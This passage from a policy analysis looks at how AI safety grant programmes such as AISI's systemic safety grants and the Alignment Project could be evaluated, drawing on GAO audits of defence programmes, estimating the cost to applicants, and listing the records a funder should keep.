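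GAO recommended regular checks on each program's handover strategy, more training, and wider release of technical data. The Defense Department declined to order any of these, replying that DARPA's director already discussed handover throughout a program and that a DARPA office recorded each program's final status. GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented. The audit predates XAI, GARD and the other AI programs, so it is not evidence about their results. Publishing the office's records for those programs would be an easy way to answer GAO's criticism.

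Handing over a technology does not show that anyone used it. An earlier GAO audit found that defence programs for moving technology into service reported average success rates above 70 percent. But about a quarter of the projects had gone to places such as test centres for further development, and most of the programs did not track a technology after handing it over. By this standard, GARD's transfer to the Pentagon's AI office in 2024 would have counted as a success whether or not anyone used the software afterwards.

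The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which adapts commercial technology for the armed forces, responded more favourably to an audit. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* recommended that the unit set performance goals and establish a way to use the results. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the unit agreed with every recommendation, but this was more than a year after it announced the strategy that the goals were meant to measure.

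### What AISI asks its grantees to report

The AI Safety Institute's rules for its systemic safety grants require quarterly updates on money and performance, regular meetings and a final report. The institute wanted the first phase to guide larger grants and to create a shared understanding of systemic safety among the grantees and beyond. Judging whether that understanding has grown requires knowing what it was at the start. A short questionnaire for all 82 shortlisted teams, before the awards and again a year later, would have shown whether the winners' views had converged more than those of the other teams.

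Alignment Project teams must submit a final evaluation report on their findings, deliverables and overall impact. The AI Security Institute has the project's own staff check these reports to see whether each team achieved what it agreed to do. This is useful for managing grants, but it doesn't show whether a grant made a difference, because the team might have done the same work without it. The staff also have some interest in a good result, so an outside evaluator should assess the program as a whole.

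A near-miss study needs information about rejected applicants, and the rules on personal data may restrict its use. Applicants for the systemic grants were told that AISI and its partners would use their details only to process the application, unless they consented to other uses. The rules did allow the funders to keep data to evaluate the competition, but it is unclear whether that covers tracking rejected applicants' careers. The funders could have settled this by asking for consent on the application form.

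### The cost of applying

Researchers also spend time applying before a program funds anything. Applicants to the Alignment Project spent an estimated 3,900 working days on this, assuming three days for each expression of interest and 15 for each full proposal. At £400 a day, that time cost almost £1.6 million, or 6 percent of the £27 million fund. Teams that won nothing bore over 70 percent of that cost.

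The estimate depends mostly on how long applicants spent on 1,200 words. The cost falls to about £0.5 million if the short form took one day and the full proposal five, and rises to £2.4 million if they took five and 20 days. These figures exclude AISI's own time, including weeks of coaching. Some of the applicants' work was useful in itself, because writing a plan can improve it and a rejected team can submit it elsewhere.

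The systemic grants were probably more expensive relative to their size. If each application took a week, applying cost £600,000, or 15 percent of the £4 million first phase. If each took three days, it cost 9 percent. Reviewing added much less. UKRI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024) asked reviewers for about three hours each, so 150 reviewers would have spent 450 hours, or roughly 60 working days.

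A funder can shift the work of a grant competition as well as reduce it. In an August 2026 call for research on explainable AI, UKRI (2026) shortened the applications but required all applicants to review one another's proposals, and it acknowledged that this would give project leaders more work than usual. An estimate of applicants' work has to include both writing and reviewing proposals.

### Records to keep from the first day

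Most of these tests are cheap if the funder plans for them and very difficult if it starts five years later. It should keep:

- Every application, with each reviewer's score, the panel's ranking and the reason for any decision that departed from it.
- Applicants' consent to follow-up, including from those who lose, and permission to keep the data long enough to use it.
- A baseline for every shortlisted team: its recent papers, subjects, staff and funding.
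- The time each team spent applying, which needs only one extra question on the form.
- Other funding, both for winners and for near misses. The Alignment Project already requires applicants to declare money from other sources.
- The dates of the decision, the signed agreement, the first payment and the first new hire.
- Changes to each project, including abandoned ideas and negative results, so that success stories are not the only ones left.
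- The people each grant trained, and where they work two and five years later.
- Likely users, named before the work starts, and what each of them eventually did with the result.

Before it announces any winners, the funder should also write down what it will measure, when, and how large an effect would justify another round. AISI can still do much of this for the Alignment Project, because most results have yet to appear. It would need to contact the 41 near-miss teams soon, while they still remember what they planned to do and can say who, if anyone, is paying for it.
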